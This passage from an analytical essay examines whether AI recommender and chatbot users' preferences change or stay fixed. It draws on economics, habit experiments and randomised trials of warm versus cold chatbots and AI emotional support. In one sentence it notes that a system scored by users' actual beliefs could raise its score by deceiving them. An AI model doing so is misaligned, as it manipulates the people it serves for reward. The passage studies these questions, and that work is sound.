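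Part of it is factual, however. If preferences are mental states that depend on the brain, then a drug that alters the brain as much as heroin does could plausibly change fundamental preferences directly, as could a brain injury, adolescence or pregnancy. Stigler and Becker show that a model with fixed tastes can produce an addict's behaviour, but they give no reason to think the drug leaves her tastes unchanged. This argument won't persuade an economist who uses "preference" only to summarise choices. But it is strong for anyone who wants a recommender to serve a person's interests, since they presumably care about what goes on in her mind. It is weaker for a week of listening to jazz, which has no known effect on the brain like heroin's, and where becoming a better listener is a plausible explanation.

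### The triviality objection

A more basic objection to the fixed reading is that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Suppose a listener picks each evening's genre by tossing a coin. If we assign a utility of 1 to the week she ends up with and 0 to each of the other 63 possible weeks, her choices maximise a fixed preference over histories, although she has no such preference. Theorem 2 is just as permissive, because it turns any objective for a changing reward into a static one.

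Jacobs (2016) argues in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that theorists can rationalise any observed sequence of decisions with stable preferences if they make the preferences complex enough. If they can't find anything that changed along with the behaviour, they can assume that something unobservable did. Jacobs suggests that the human capital in Stigler and Becker's model might be a prime example of this. He concludes that, strictly speaking, whether preferences are stable is a matter of definition.

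The changing-preferences reading has the same problem, since each reading can be translated into the other. Economists who defend fixed tastes have long complained that changing tastes can explain anything, and Jacobs replies that the complaint applies equally to their own models.

Defenders of the fixed reading often answer that a model may treat one option as two only where the difference matters to the person. A listener can notice and care about the difference between hearing song A after song B and hearing it twice in a row, but almost no one cares whether they hear it on an even-numbered date. With this restriction, a person's choices can contradict the model. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* requires any good account of preference to allow people to violate the axioms of rational choice, because otherwise the theory would be useless for many purposes.

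It is hard to decide what matters to the listener. If her choices are the only evidence, then any difference that would make them consistent will seem to matter, and the restriction rules nothing out. Dietrich and List report a related argument by the philosopher John Broome, who argues that if rationality requires only consistency, it imposes hardly any constraints. To avoid this problem, a modeller needs evidence other than the choices the model is meant to explain. For example, the listener might complain about repeats without being asked, or accept a slightly worse song to avoid one.

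It also helps to commit to a model before seeing more data. The utility function for the jazz week depends only on the number of jazz evenings, so it implies she is indifferent between jazz on Monday and Tuesday and jazz on Monday and Saturday. If she isn't, the model is wrong. The modeller can add the gap between jazz evenings as a factor, which is reasonable if she says she needs time to absorb the music. But if the model needs a new factor for every new week, it only records what she did.

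The view that preferences change can take on similar commitments. In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020), a person's ranking of attributes stays fixed, but the set of attributes she considers can change when she becomes aware of a new one. If she reverses a choice, the model has to explain the reversal by an attribute she has newly noticed. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze write that without the fixed ranking, an observer could fit the model to any data.

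They also show why watching someone over time is useful. Suppose two employers are indifferent between Black and non-Black candidates. One considers race but thinks it makes no difference, while the other refuses to consider it. Their hiring records look the same until both hear about an affirmative action policy. The first may then start to favour Black candidates, while the second may change nothing.

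### Six causes to check

Stigler and Becker's approach is still useful even if tastes do sometimes change. Their examples are a reminder to look for a new skill or belief before concluding that a user's preferences have shifted. The table lists six causes of a changing reward, including some they didn't discuss.

| Cause | What changed | Reading that fits | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted measure | The link between the number and what she values | Neither | Other measures of the same thing don't move with it |
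| Satiation | Her appetite or attention, for now | Fixed | The reward recovers after a rest |
| Acquired skill | What she is able to get from the option | Fixed | She can notice or do things that she couldn't before |
| New information | Her beliefs | Fixed | Her rating moves when she learns a fact, and moves back if it proves false |
| New fundamental liking | What she wants for its own sake | Change | Her rating has moved although her skill and relevant beliefs have not |
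| Weakened self-control | Her ability to stick to her plans | Fixed for the plan, change for the moment | She restricts her own future choices, or regrets them afterwards |

It makes sense to check the measure first, because if the number no longer tracks what she values, changes in it aren't evidence about her preferences. Clicks on jazz could rise because the app has started to use more sensational titles. Some measures are wrong from the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives several examples of systems that learn what people want from their behaviour and mistake human error for preference. Such a system might infer that people prefer clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. A measure like this can also drift without any change to the app, for example when a tired user starts to click more carelessly.

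Timing is the main clue to satiation. In the two-song example, one evening off restores a song's full reward, which suggests that the listener still likes the song and also likes variety. If she still can't stand it after a year's rest, satiation is a poor explanation. It can also help to separate bodily from attentional satiation. Someone who has just eaten needs time before she wants another meal, but someone who has stopped noticing a phone reminder may respond again as soon as its wording changes.

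Skill and liking are harder to separate, because they often grow together. The best evidence of skill is an ability that doesn't depend on enjoyment, such as telling two soloists apart. A critic may hear everything in a jazz solo and still prefer pop. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a wine drinker who has always known something about a wine's acidity and oak but has never cared about either. She could start to care without gaining new information or a better palate.

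Information can change a rating in more than one way. *Preference Discovery* models people who don't know their own tastes until they have tried things. Such a listener would choose jazz more often as she discovered that she liked it. But if her taste had been the same all along, she should have enjoyed the first evening as much as the sixth. Discovery therefore explains a rise in clicks, or in how much she expects to enjoy jazz, much better than a rise in how much she reports enjoying it afterwards. To explain her enjoyment ratings, the new information would have to change the experience itself, as it might if she learned that the band was improvising.

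News can also change someone's fundamental preferences without giving her a reason to change them. A woman whose brother dies may lose all pleasure in the songs they used to play together, though she has learned nothing new about the songs. To tell such a change from a derived one, it helps to ask whether the news, together with what she already wanted, would justify the new rating.

The clearest candidates for a new fundamental liking are often dramatic. Dietrich and List (2011) mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a racist who gives up his racism after getting to know a neighbour. They also point out that these changes can run in either direction. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring about poverty while still knowing everything he used to know about it, which is difficult to describe as learning. Music tastes rarely change so sharply,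 which is one reason to be cautious about attributing the jazz listener's change to a new fundamental liking. This explanation shouldn't become the default whenever the other causes fail to explain a change.

Weakened self-control doesn't fit either reading neatly. Suppose a user plans to stop watching videos at eleven, keeps watching until one, and the next day asks the app to lock her out at night. Her plan may reflect a stable ranking of whole evenings, but her choices at midnight don't follow it. Jacobs notes that an observer can't test whether preferences are stable separately from whether behaviour is rational, because a surprising choice could come from a failure of either. The request to be locked out is more informative than the two hours of watching, because it shows that she expects to break her plan and doesn't want to.

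Asking her what happened will help, but people can be wrong about the cause. Jacobs describes research suggesting that someone who wants to see herself as consistent may blame her changed behaviour on circumstances when her preferences have in fact changed. People with limited time and attention may instead mistake new information for a new preference.

Several causes can also act at once. A fourth jazz evening in a row might give a reward of 8 because better listening has raised it to 10 and repetition has lowered it by 2. The reward could stay level all week while both effects grew. Each influence on the reward therefore has to be sorted separately. The next step is to find comparisons that vary one influence at a time.

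### Whether to count satiation as a change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* largely agrees with the table about satiation. The paper calls it "debatable" whether someone's reward function has changed when she doesn't want her AI assistant to serve breakfast because she has just eaten, and it suggests that satiation, bodily urges and changes of belief generally shouldn't count as reward changes. But its formal model leaves this open, because it defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her evaluations in her present condition. If that method can't distinguish a full stomach from a new dislike of breakfast, both will appear as changes in reward.

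The main reason for staying neutral is that current methods for learning rewards don't separate these causes, and according to the paper, probably none will do so fully any time soon. Even a method that could separate them would leave designers with a choice. For example, if a system could measure a user's beliefs apart from everything else that affects her ratings, its designers would still have to decide whether to score an evening by her actual beliefs or by the beliefs she would have if she knew the truth. If they chose her actual beliefs, the system could raise its score by deceiving her.

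## Test which reading fits the user

Checking whether the listener is dynamically consistent is a better test of which reading fits her than collecting more ratings of the same kind, which won't show the difference. She can be dynamically inconsistent if her preferences change, but not if she has one fixed ranking of histories.

### Dynamic consistency as the test

Call the part of the week that has already happened h, and two ways it could continue c and c′. The full histories are then (h, c) and (h, c′). Dynamic consistency requires that:

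she prefers c to c′ after h if and only if she preferred (h, c) to (h, c′) in advance.

Dietrich uses the same condition to distinguish two kinds of change. If someone's taste for wine develops while her preferences over complete histories stay the same, he calls the change "non radical". He equates a change in fundamental preferences with dynamic inconsistency.

The two-song example passes the test easily. On Monday morning, the listener says she would want song B on Tuesday if the app played song A that night. On Tuesday, after hearing A, she still says B. The diner who had pizza for lunch could likewise have said at breakfast that she would want something else for dinner, which may be why it seemed so odd to say that her taste in food had changed.

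A log of ratings lacks the advance ranking, so someone has to ask her for it before the first jazz evening.

The condition also assumes that she has the same information both times. If she learns on Wednesday that Thursday's jazz concert is a recording of her favourite singer, she can switch from pop to jazz without any change in what she wants.

### Asking about the jazz week

For the jazz example, the procedure could go as follows.

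1. On Monday, before any music, describe both weeks truthfully. Include how similar listeners rated them: 5 every evening for pop, and 2 for the first jazz evening, rising to 12 for the sixth. Ask her to predict her own ratings.
2. Ask her to choose between six evenings of jazz and six of pop.
3. Ask her to suppose that the first three evenings have been jazz, and to choose between jazz and pop for the last three.
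4. Play jazz for three evenings.
5. On Thursday, ask her again to choose between jazz and pop for the last three evenings, in the same words. Then ask which of the two whole weeks she would now choose.

It helps if her answers have consequences. The app could tell listeners that it will give a few of them, picked at random, exactly what they choose.

Without the third step, the test would produce false alarms. Suppose pop gives 8 an evening instead of 5. Six evenings of pop total 48 and six of jazz total 42, so a listener who ranks weeks by their totals chooses pop on Monday. If the app plays three jazz evenings anyway, the last three will give 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 if they are jazz and 24 if they are pop, so on Thursday she chooses jazz. Her choice has changed because the low-scoring jazz evenings have already happened, but her ranking of weeks is the same. If someone had asked her on Monday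 what she would want after three jazz evenings, she would have said more jazz.

With pop back at 5, the answers from steps 3 and 5 can form four patterns.

| Monday's answer | Thursday's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Jazz | The fixed reading fits |
| Pop | Jazz | Her preferences changed, or Monday's forecast was wrong |
| Jazz | Pop | She tired of jazz unexpectedly, or didn't keep to her plan |
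| Pop | Pop | A fixed ranking fits, but not the one that adds up her ratings |

The change reading most naturally predicts the switch from pop to jazz. If she judges all six evenings on Monday by her tastes that day, three of jazz and three of pop are worth 3 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 21, and six of jazz are worth 12, so she plans to go back to pop on Thursday. But by Thursday she rates jazz 8 and pop 5, so she wants to continue with jazz.

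If she answers jazz both times, her ranking of weeks was stable, but her taste in sounds may still have changed, because someone can want to become a jazz lover and then become one. In Dietrich's terms, that change would not be radical.

If she answers pop both times, that would be a problem for the reward model. On Thursday she rates jazz above pop but still chooses pop, so her ratings must leave out something she cares about. Perhaps she admires the jazz but misses singing along.

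The whole-week question at the end is a further check. On the fixed reading, she should rank six evenings of jazz against six of pop as she did on Monday, even though a week of only pop is no longer possible. Her answer deserves less weight because nothing now depends on it.

A single switch is weak evidence, since people often answer the same question differently for no good reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six questions within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question changed about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

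If 15 of 100 listeners switched their answers between Monday and Thursday, noise alone could explain it. The direction of the switches is more informative than their number. Noise should produce about as many switches from jazz to pop as from pop to jazz, whereas a taste for jazz that grows with listening should produce mostly switches to jazz. Asking each question twice in one sitting would also show how much noise to expect.

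### Telling a changed taste from a wrong forecast

A listener can switch from pop to jazz because she misjudged on Monday how much she would enjoy the later evenings. One common error is projection bias, where people overestimate how similar their future tastes will be to their present ones. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, give examples of people who buy more food when hungry and people who find the idea of a Christmas turkey unappealing just after Thanksgiving dinner.

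Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, use a simple formula for this bias. A person chooses as if her future enjoyment were a weighted average of what it would be with her present tastes and what it would be with the tastes she will actually have. Let α be the weight on her present tastes. On Monday, our listener would rate three jazz evenings 2 each, for a total of 6. After three evenings of practice, she will rate them 8, 10 and 12, for a total of 30. So for the last three evenings of a jazz week she acts on a total of:

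6α + 30(1 − α) = 30 − 24α

Three evenings of pop total 15. If α is above 0.625, she says on Monday that she would want to go back to pop. By Thursday, she rates jazz an 8 by her present tastes and chooses it whatever α is. She has switched even though she always wanted the week with the highest total.

Her predictions from the first step help to identify this error. If she predicted a 3 for the fourth jazz evening and would now give it an 8, her forecast was wrong. If she is given the corrected forecast and asked again, she can no longer answer with Monday's tastes, because she has now heard three evenings of jazz. The same is true if she is asked what she would have chosen on Monday had she known.

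One solution is to correct other people's forecasts. The app could randomly divide new listeners into two groups, describe the music to both, and show only the second group how similar listeners' ratings rose. If the second group switches much less often, wrong forecasts probably caused many of the switches. If people who predicted their ratings accurately still switch from pop to jazz, that is better evidence that their preferences changed. Another solution is to show the same listener how far off her jazz predictions were, then repeat the test with an unfamiliar genre, such as flamenco.

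Correcting the forecast may not be enough, because someone can accept that she will rate jazz 12 without being able to imagine what that will be like. She may also answer a question about six evenings by thinking only about the first. Baucells and Sarin call this narrow bracketing, and in their model people who decide one period at a time end up with much less enjoyment than people who plan the whole sequence. The questions should therefore describe complete weeks, evening by evening.

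### What purchase records can add

Using choices people have already made would be much cheaper. Crawford (2009) devised such a test for habits in *Habits Revealed*. In his model, a household has one unchanging utility function, and its satisfaction each quarter depends partly on how much of a habit-forming good it bought in earlier quarters. The household also knows future prices and plans for them. The model therefore combines the fixed reading with perfect foresight.

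Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs $3, and smoking it lowers a person's satisfaction next quarter by the equivalent of $1. If she plans ahead, she buys packets until the last one is worth $4 to her now. An observer can't see the $4 or the $1, but their difference must equal the shop price. Her purchases at different prices limit what the two values could be. For each household, Crawford searched for such values and a discount rate that would make all its purchases optimal under some well-behaved utility function. If the search fails, no such function can explain what the household bought.

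Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, using a survey that followed each household for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. He also calculated how often each version of the test would reject random spending. The table converts this into the share of random spending that would pass.

| Model | Households that pass | Random spending that would pass | Difference (percentage points) |
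|---|---|---|---|
| Each quarter considered separately | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Planning ahead, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| One-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

These results are some evidence for habits, but much weaker evidence than the pass rates alone suggest. Adding a two-quarter tobacco habit raises the pass rate from under 5% to over 91%, but about four-fifths of random spending would pass that version too. Crawford mentions a proposal by the economist Reinhard Selten to judge such models by the difference in the last column. By this standard, the two-quarter tobacco habit does best, and the one-quarter habit does no better than chance.

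It is weaker still as evidence for the fixed reading, because the comparison is with random spending rather than with people whose preferences change. Crawford warns that data can fit a wrong model, and notes that some households in his sample fit at least three models. Quarterly totals can also smooth spending in a way that looks like habit. A failed test is also hard to interpret. Half of the households that failed the one-quarter tobacco test would have passed if the assumed interest rate had been changed by just half a percentage point.

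Better purchase data wouldn't help us choose between the readings for consumers like Donaldson and Selden's, whose spending fits both changing and unchanging tastes. That consumer did revise her plan after the first month, but Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which a person with changing tastes doesn't revise her plan.

### Announcing a reward in advance

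An experimenter can learn more by changing what people expect and seeing whether they prepare for it. In the version of the jazz example where pop gives 8 an evening, a week of pop beats a week of jazz by 48 to 42. Suppose the app announces on Monday a bonus of 3 for each jazz evening from Thursday on, which raises the jazz week's total to 51. A listener who plans ahead starts on jazz that Monday, three evenings before the bonus begins, because she wants to be good at listening to it by then. A listener who considers only the present evening plays pop on Monday and still plays it on Thursday, because a first jazz evening is worth only 5 even with the bonus.

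Economists used to look for this kind of planning in ordinary sales data by testing whether people's consumption in one period was related to their consumption in the next, after accounting for prices and past consumption. They treated a positive relationship as a sign that people were preparing for the future. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017) explain in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* that Auld and Grootendorst showed milk passes this test as well as cigarettes do, though hardly anyone is addicted to milk. Prices tend to stay high or low for a while, so purchases in neighbouring periods can look alike even if nobody plans. This serial correlation would also affect a music app's logs, because a listener in a month-long jazz mood will play jazz this week and next week whether or not she is building a skill.

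Hussam and colleagues avoided the problem by announcing a future change to some households at random. Their experiment covered 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal, India. Many of the households received a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press. The researchers told some of these households, almost eight weeks ahead, that a surveyor would start reporting back to them on how often they washed their hands. The researchers circled the start date on the family's calendar and put it on a sticker on the dispenser. Other households got the same dispenser but were not promised reports.

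Before monitoring started, families who expected it were 5.2 percentage points (22.5%) more likely to use the dispenser around dinnertime than families who didn't. The gap grew to 8 points (39%) in the last three weeks before monitoring, as one would expect if families were building up a habit. The habit also seems to have been real, because in the month after monitoring ended, families who had been monitored were still 9.6 points more likely to wash than families with only a dispenser.

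People in a parallel group already earned a ticket, exchangeable for household goods, for each day they washed at dinnertime. Some of them learned in advance that the reward would triple but didn't prepare at all. Hussam and colleagues argue that these people had little reason to prepare, since tripling the tickets eventually raised washing by only about 2 points. *Rational Habit Formation* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, also concludes that people wash more when they expect monitoring.

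Families may also have washed early because they felt watched from the day of the announcement, or because the repeated reminders of the date kept soap on their minds. Hussam and colleagues reply that families who expected monitoring behaved differently from families who were being monitored. They add that the surveyors' visits reminded everyone about handwashing, and that expecting monitoring had a further effect. These replies make simple confusion unlikely, but it is harder to rule out that people just wanted to make a good impression.

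Allcott and colleagues used a similar design and got a very different result. In spring 2020, they recruited Americans with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The main results cover 1,933 people. A randomly chosen quarter learned that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period starting three weeks later.

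While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is a habit. Someone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down as soon as she heard about the payments, to make the paid weeks easier. But use fell by only 5.1 minutes a day before the payments began, a drop that was only marginally statistically significant. Most of the drop came in the first half of the wait, whereas someone planning ahead would have cut down more near the end. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the early response was 12% of what their model predicts for people who fully consider the habit.

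The participants knew about the habit, however. They correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use and that some of the reduction would last, but they hardly acted on these roughly accurate forecasts. This is a problem for the plan of correcting a listener's forecast and asking again, because she might believe that she will rate jazz 12 by Saturday and still choose as if she would rate it 2.

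Early preparation is therefore better evidence than its absence. If people give something up now to make a later activity easier, they are comparing sequences, as the fixed reading predicts. But someone who expected her preferences to change might also prepare. If people don't prepare, they may have changing preferences, or a fixed ranking that they don't pay enough attention to. The habit also doesn't show whether the change was bad for them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction*, a later review of the experiment, that habit formation could reflect learning or investment that benefits users.

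How long an experimenter tracks behavior also matters. *Making healthy practices habitual* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that families in the handwashing experiment who had earned tickets kept washing more for several months after the tickets stopped, then fell back to the level of families with only a dispenser. The following winter, they washed almost twice as much as the dispenser-only families. A test in the autumn would have suggested that the habit was gone.

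### Paying to remove an option

People who expect their preferences to change may try to limit what they can choose later. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) build on this idea by studying how a person ranks the decision problems she could face, such as a choice from a longer or shorter list of options. They give conditions under which these rankings identify a model of changing tastes that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. In this model, a person predicts what she will choose later and picks the best plan that her later self will carry out.

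Suppose our listener says on Monday that she wants to hear pop after three jazz evenings, but she expects to choose jazz that Thursday. She might then prefer an app that stops offering jazz on Thursday over one that keeps offering both. If she had a fixed ranking and always followed it, she would have no reason to give up the jazz, since she could choose not to play it.

But wanting to remove an option can also be a sign of temptation. She may always think that she ought to play pop, and want to avoid the effort of resisting jazz. It would help to ask her to rank three apps: one with only pop, one with only jazz, and one with both. In Strotz's model, she expects to play jazz on the app with both, so she ranks it no higher than the app with only jazz. If she is tempted but expects to resist, she ranks the app with both above the one with only jazz and below the one with only pop. If she is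 tempted and expects to give in, her ranking is the same as in Strotz's model, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

The phone experiment shows how common demand for such limits can be. Allcott and colleagues let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits on their apps. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% of this group still had limits strict enough to matter in the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps and browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to self-control problems. In their model, the user's view of how much she should use her phone doesn't change, but she feels an extra pull towards using it at the moment of choice.

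Carrera and colleagues found that people may accept commitments because they are confused or want to please the experimenter. Those explanations seem less likely for limits that people kept for twelve weeks, and the people who used the limits most also tended to report more signs of addiction.

A lack of demand for limits isn't good evidence against temptation. *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (2011) describes a person who has a consistent view of what she should choose, but is also tempted when she decides which options to keep. She may leave her phone unlocked tonight because she is already tempted to watch videos. The paper proposes putting some time between the choice and its consequences. For example, a recommender could ask her which limits she wants for next month rather than for tonight.

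### When asking changes the answer

All these methods can affect the preferences they are supposed to measure. In West Bengal, handwashing rose around the surveyors' visits even in homes that had only a dispenser. In the phone experiment, the surveys took people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance.

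The jazz test has the same weakness. A listener who said on Monday that she would want pop may choose pop on Thursday to be consistent, which would hide a change in her preferences. The description of the two weeks could also influence her. "Listeners like you rated the sixth evening 12" may be true, but it could also persuade her to choose jazz. At a minimum, the app should describe the poor early evenings as prominently as the good later ones, and use the same wording for everyone.

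A better safeguard is to ask different people at different times. The app could randomly assign listeners to two groups, give both the same description on Monday, and ask only the first group what they would want after three jazz evenings. The second group would hear the three evenings of jazz and answer for the first time on Thursday, so no one in it would have an earlier answer to stick to. If 40% of the first group chose jazz and 70% of the second did, the three evenings would have moved at least 30% of listeners from pop to jazz, allowing for sampling error. But the app would have only one answer from each person, so it couldn't tell which listeners had changed.

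## Check the readings against trials of chatbots

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to a chatbot or a person, and then asked whom they would rather talk to in future. These trials are like the jazz week, but with real users, because the researchers know each person's history and can track how their ratings change. Some of the results favour either the change reading or the fixed reading, although the researchers weren't trying to tell the two apart.

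### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used Llama 3.1 70B, but the researchers altered its behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the vector made the chatbot more "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Subtracting it made the replies colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths, from coldest to warmest. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had a record of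 earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings for the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings for the cold ones rose by 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness were about the same for warm and cold chatbots and stayed steady all month.

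Every Friday, participants also said how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher for warm chatbots than for cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all chatbots, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Over the same weeks, participants came to feel less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it.

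At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took longer and paid no more, but 44% did it. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies. Some people may have said goodbye just to be polite. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots but also fairly common with the coldest one, and warm and cold chatbots didn't differ significantly overall.

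Participants who had used warm chatbots also rated themselves more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this rating a month later. Four weeks with a warm chatbot rather than a cold one made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month.

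### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that she no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measure liking with the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting mainly with the Friday question about sadness.

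The designer of a bandit model has to choose one number as the reward. For the people in this trial, that choice largely determines what kind of model seems to fit them.

| Measure logged as reward | Change over the four weeks | Model it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging a warm chatbot was | Fell by about 3 points | Satiation |
| How helpful the chatbot was | Little change | Fixed reward |
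| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Rose by about 6 points | Rising reward |
| Feeling understood and connected | Fell by about 5 points | Satiation |

A designer who logged engagement would see the reward from a warm chatbot fall with use. Under a satiation model, they would naturally give users a break so that the reward could recover. If the designer logged the same users' wanting instead, the reward would grow with use, which would be a reason to continue without a break.

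Few companies would log sadness, but many log return visits, which also reflect wanting. The trial can't show how return visits would have changed, because the researchers paid participants to come back.

Neither curve matches its model perfectly. Satiation predicts recovery during breaks, and the two-day break every weekend could have revealed some of it, but the main analysis fits a straight line through the sessions, so it wouldn't detect a rebound on Mondays. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, whereas in the rising-reward model of Metelli and colleagues, each increase in reward is no larger than the one before.

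The late jump in sadness may partly reflect a drift in what the question measured. For the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth week it meant the conversations were over for good. So someone whose attachment hadn't changed since the first week could still give a higher answer. The 6-point difference between warm and cold chatbots is more reliable, because both groups faced the same ending.

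Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more and wanted it less, while 23.0% wanted it more and liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would want it more and like it less. Together with the odds ratio they report, this implies that roughly 25% of people show this pattern with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. So most people who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The sorting considers only the direction of each trend, so a very small fall in liking counts as much as a large one, although the researchers ran further checks on the size of the trends.

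Other evidence also suggests caution about calling this dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, describe an earlier five-week trial in which people assigned to use AI for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it but no more dependent on it by their own account. They surveyed 114 of the participants a year later. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI after the trial had more trouble regulating their use, and this trouble was linked more closely to using AI for emotional purposes than to how often they used it. A company that logged only the number of visits could miss that difference.

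### What the four weeks changed

The fixed reading easily explains why people came to like warm chatbots less. Novelty wears off, and someone who values novelty can rank months the same way on the last day as on the first. People may have come to like cold chatbots more because they learned how to get more out of them, or because they stopped expecting a chatbot to be friendly.

The stronger interest in AI companionship is better evidence for the change reading, because people were randomly assigned to their chatbots and the interest concerns what they want beyond the trial. But the warm chatbots also changed people's beliefs. Compared with the cold ones, they moved people's view of their chatbot 14 points from "tool" towards "friend" and raised their belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points. Suppose a woman has always wanted company from someone who can care about her,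 and a month of warm conversation makes her think it a little more likely that an AI can. Her new interest in AI companions would then be a derived preference, based on an old wish and a new, possibly false belief.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the AI that people want tomorrow may depend partly on the one they use today. As in the two-song example, that can be true whether their preferences change or they have fixed preferences over histories.

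Wanting something more while liking it less is harder to classify. If it resembles a craving, it should be grouped with weakened self-control, and we would expect users to regret their use or try to limit it. Sadness on a Friday afternoon is neither regret nor an attempt to limit use, and people also feel sad when a good holiday ends.

### Talking to a partner they hadn't chosen

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, began with a much shorter history, a five-minute text chat. In two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6, participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated what they expected from discussing it with an AI and with a human, and chose between the two. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of their choice, to chat with an AI or with another participant instructed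 to be supportive. Afterwards, participants said whether they would rather discuss their next significant emotional experience with an AI companion or a human stranger.

Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. But judging by the reported numbers who chose each partner beforehand, the AI conversations don't seem to have won people over.

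| Assigned partner | People | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI rose by about 2 percentage points among people who talked to an AI and fell by about 17 among those who talked to a human. So most of the gap seems to come from people who found talking to a stranger better than they had feared. This comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", and no group went without a conversation. But both groups saw the change in wording, so it can't explain the gap between them.

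The experiments also showed a kind of history-dependence that the bandit models leave out. People who talked to an AI enjoyed the conversation more, and rated the AI as more empathic, if they had chosen to talk to an AI. Yet the AI's messages to the two groups showed no difference in empathy when the researchers scored them with a language model. Choice made no significant difference to ratings of human partners. The reward from an AI conversation can therefore depend on whether the user asked for it, so data from people who chose to talk to an AI may poorly predict how others will rate the same conversation.

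Shi and colleagues worried that a choice made right after a conversation might not last, so they also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, they ticked which partners they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues" and could tick more than one.

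| Assigned topic | Ticked AI: first day | Ticked AI: last day | Ticked a human: first day | Ticked a human: last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Preference for AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because it excludes those who missed daily tasks or surveys or hardly used the chatbot. People who disliked talking to ChatGPT were probably more likely to drop out, so the shift might have been smaller among everyone who enrolled.

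### How far new information explains the shift

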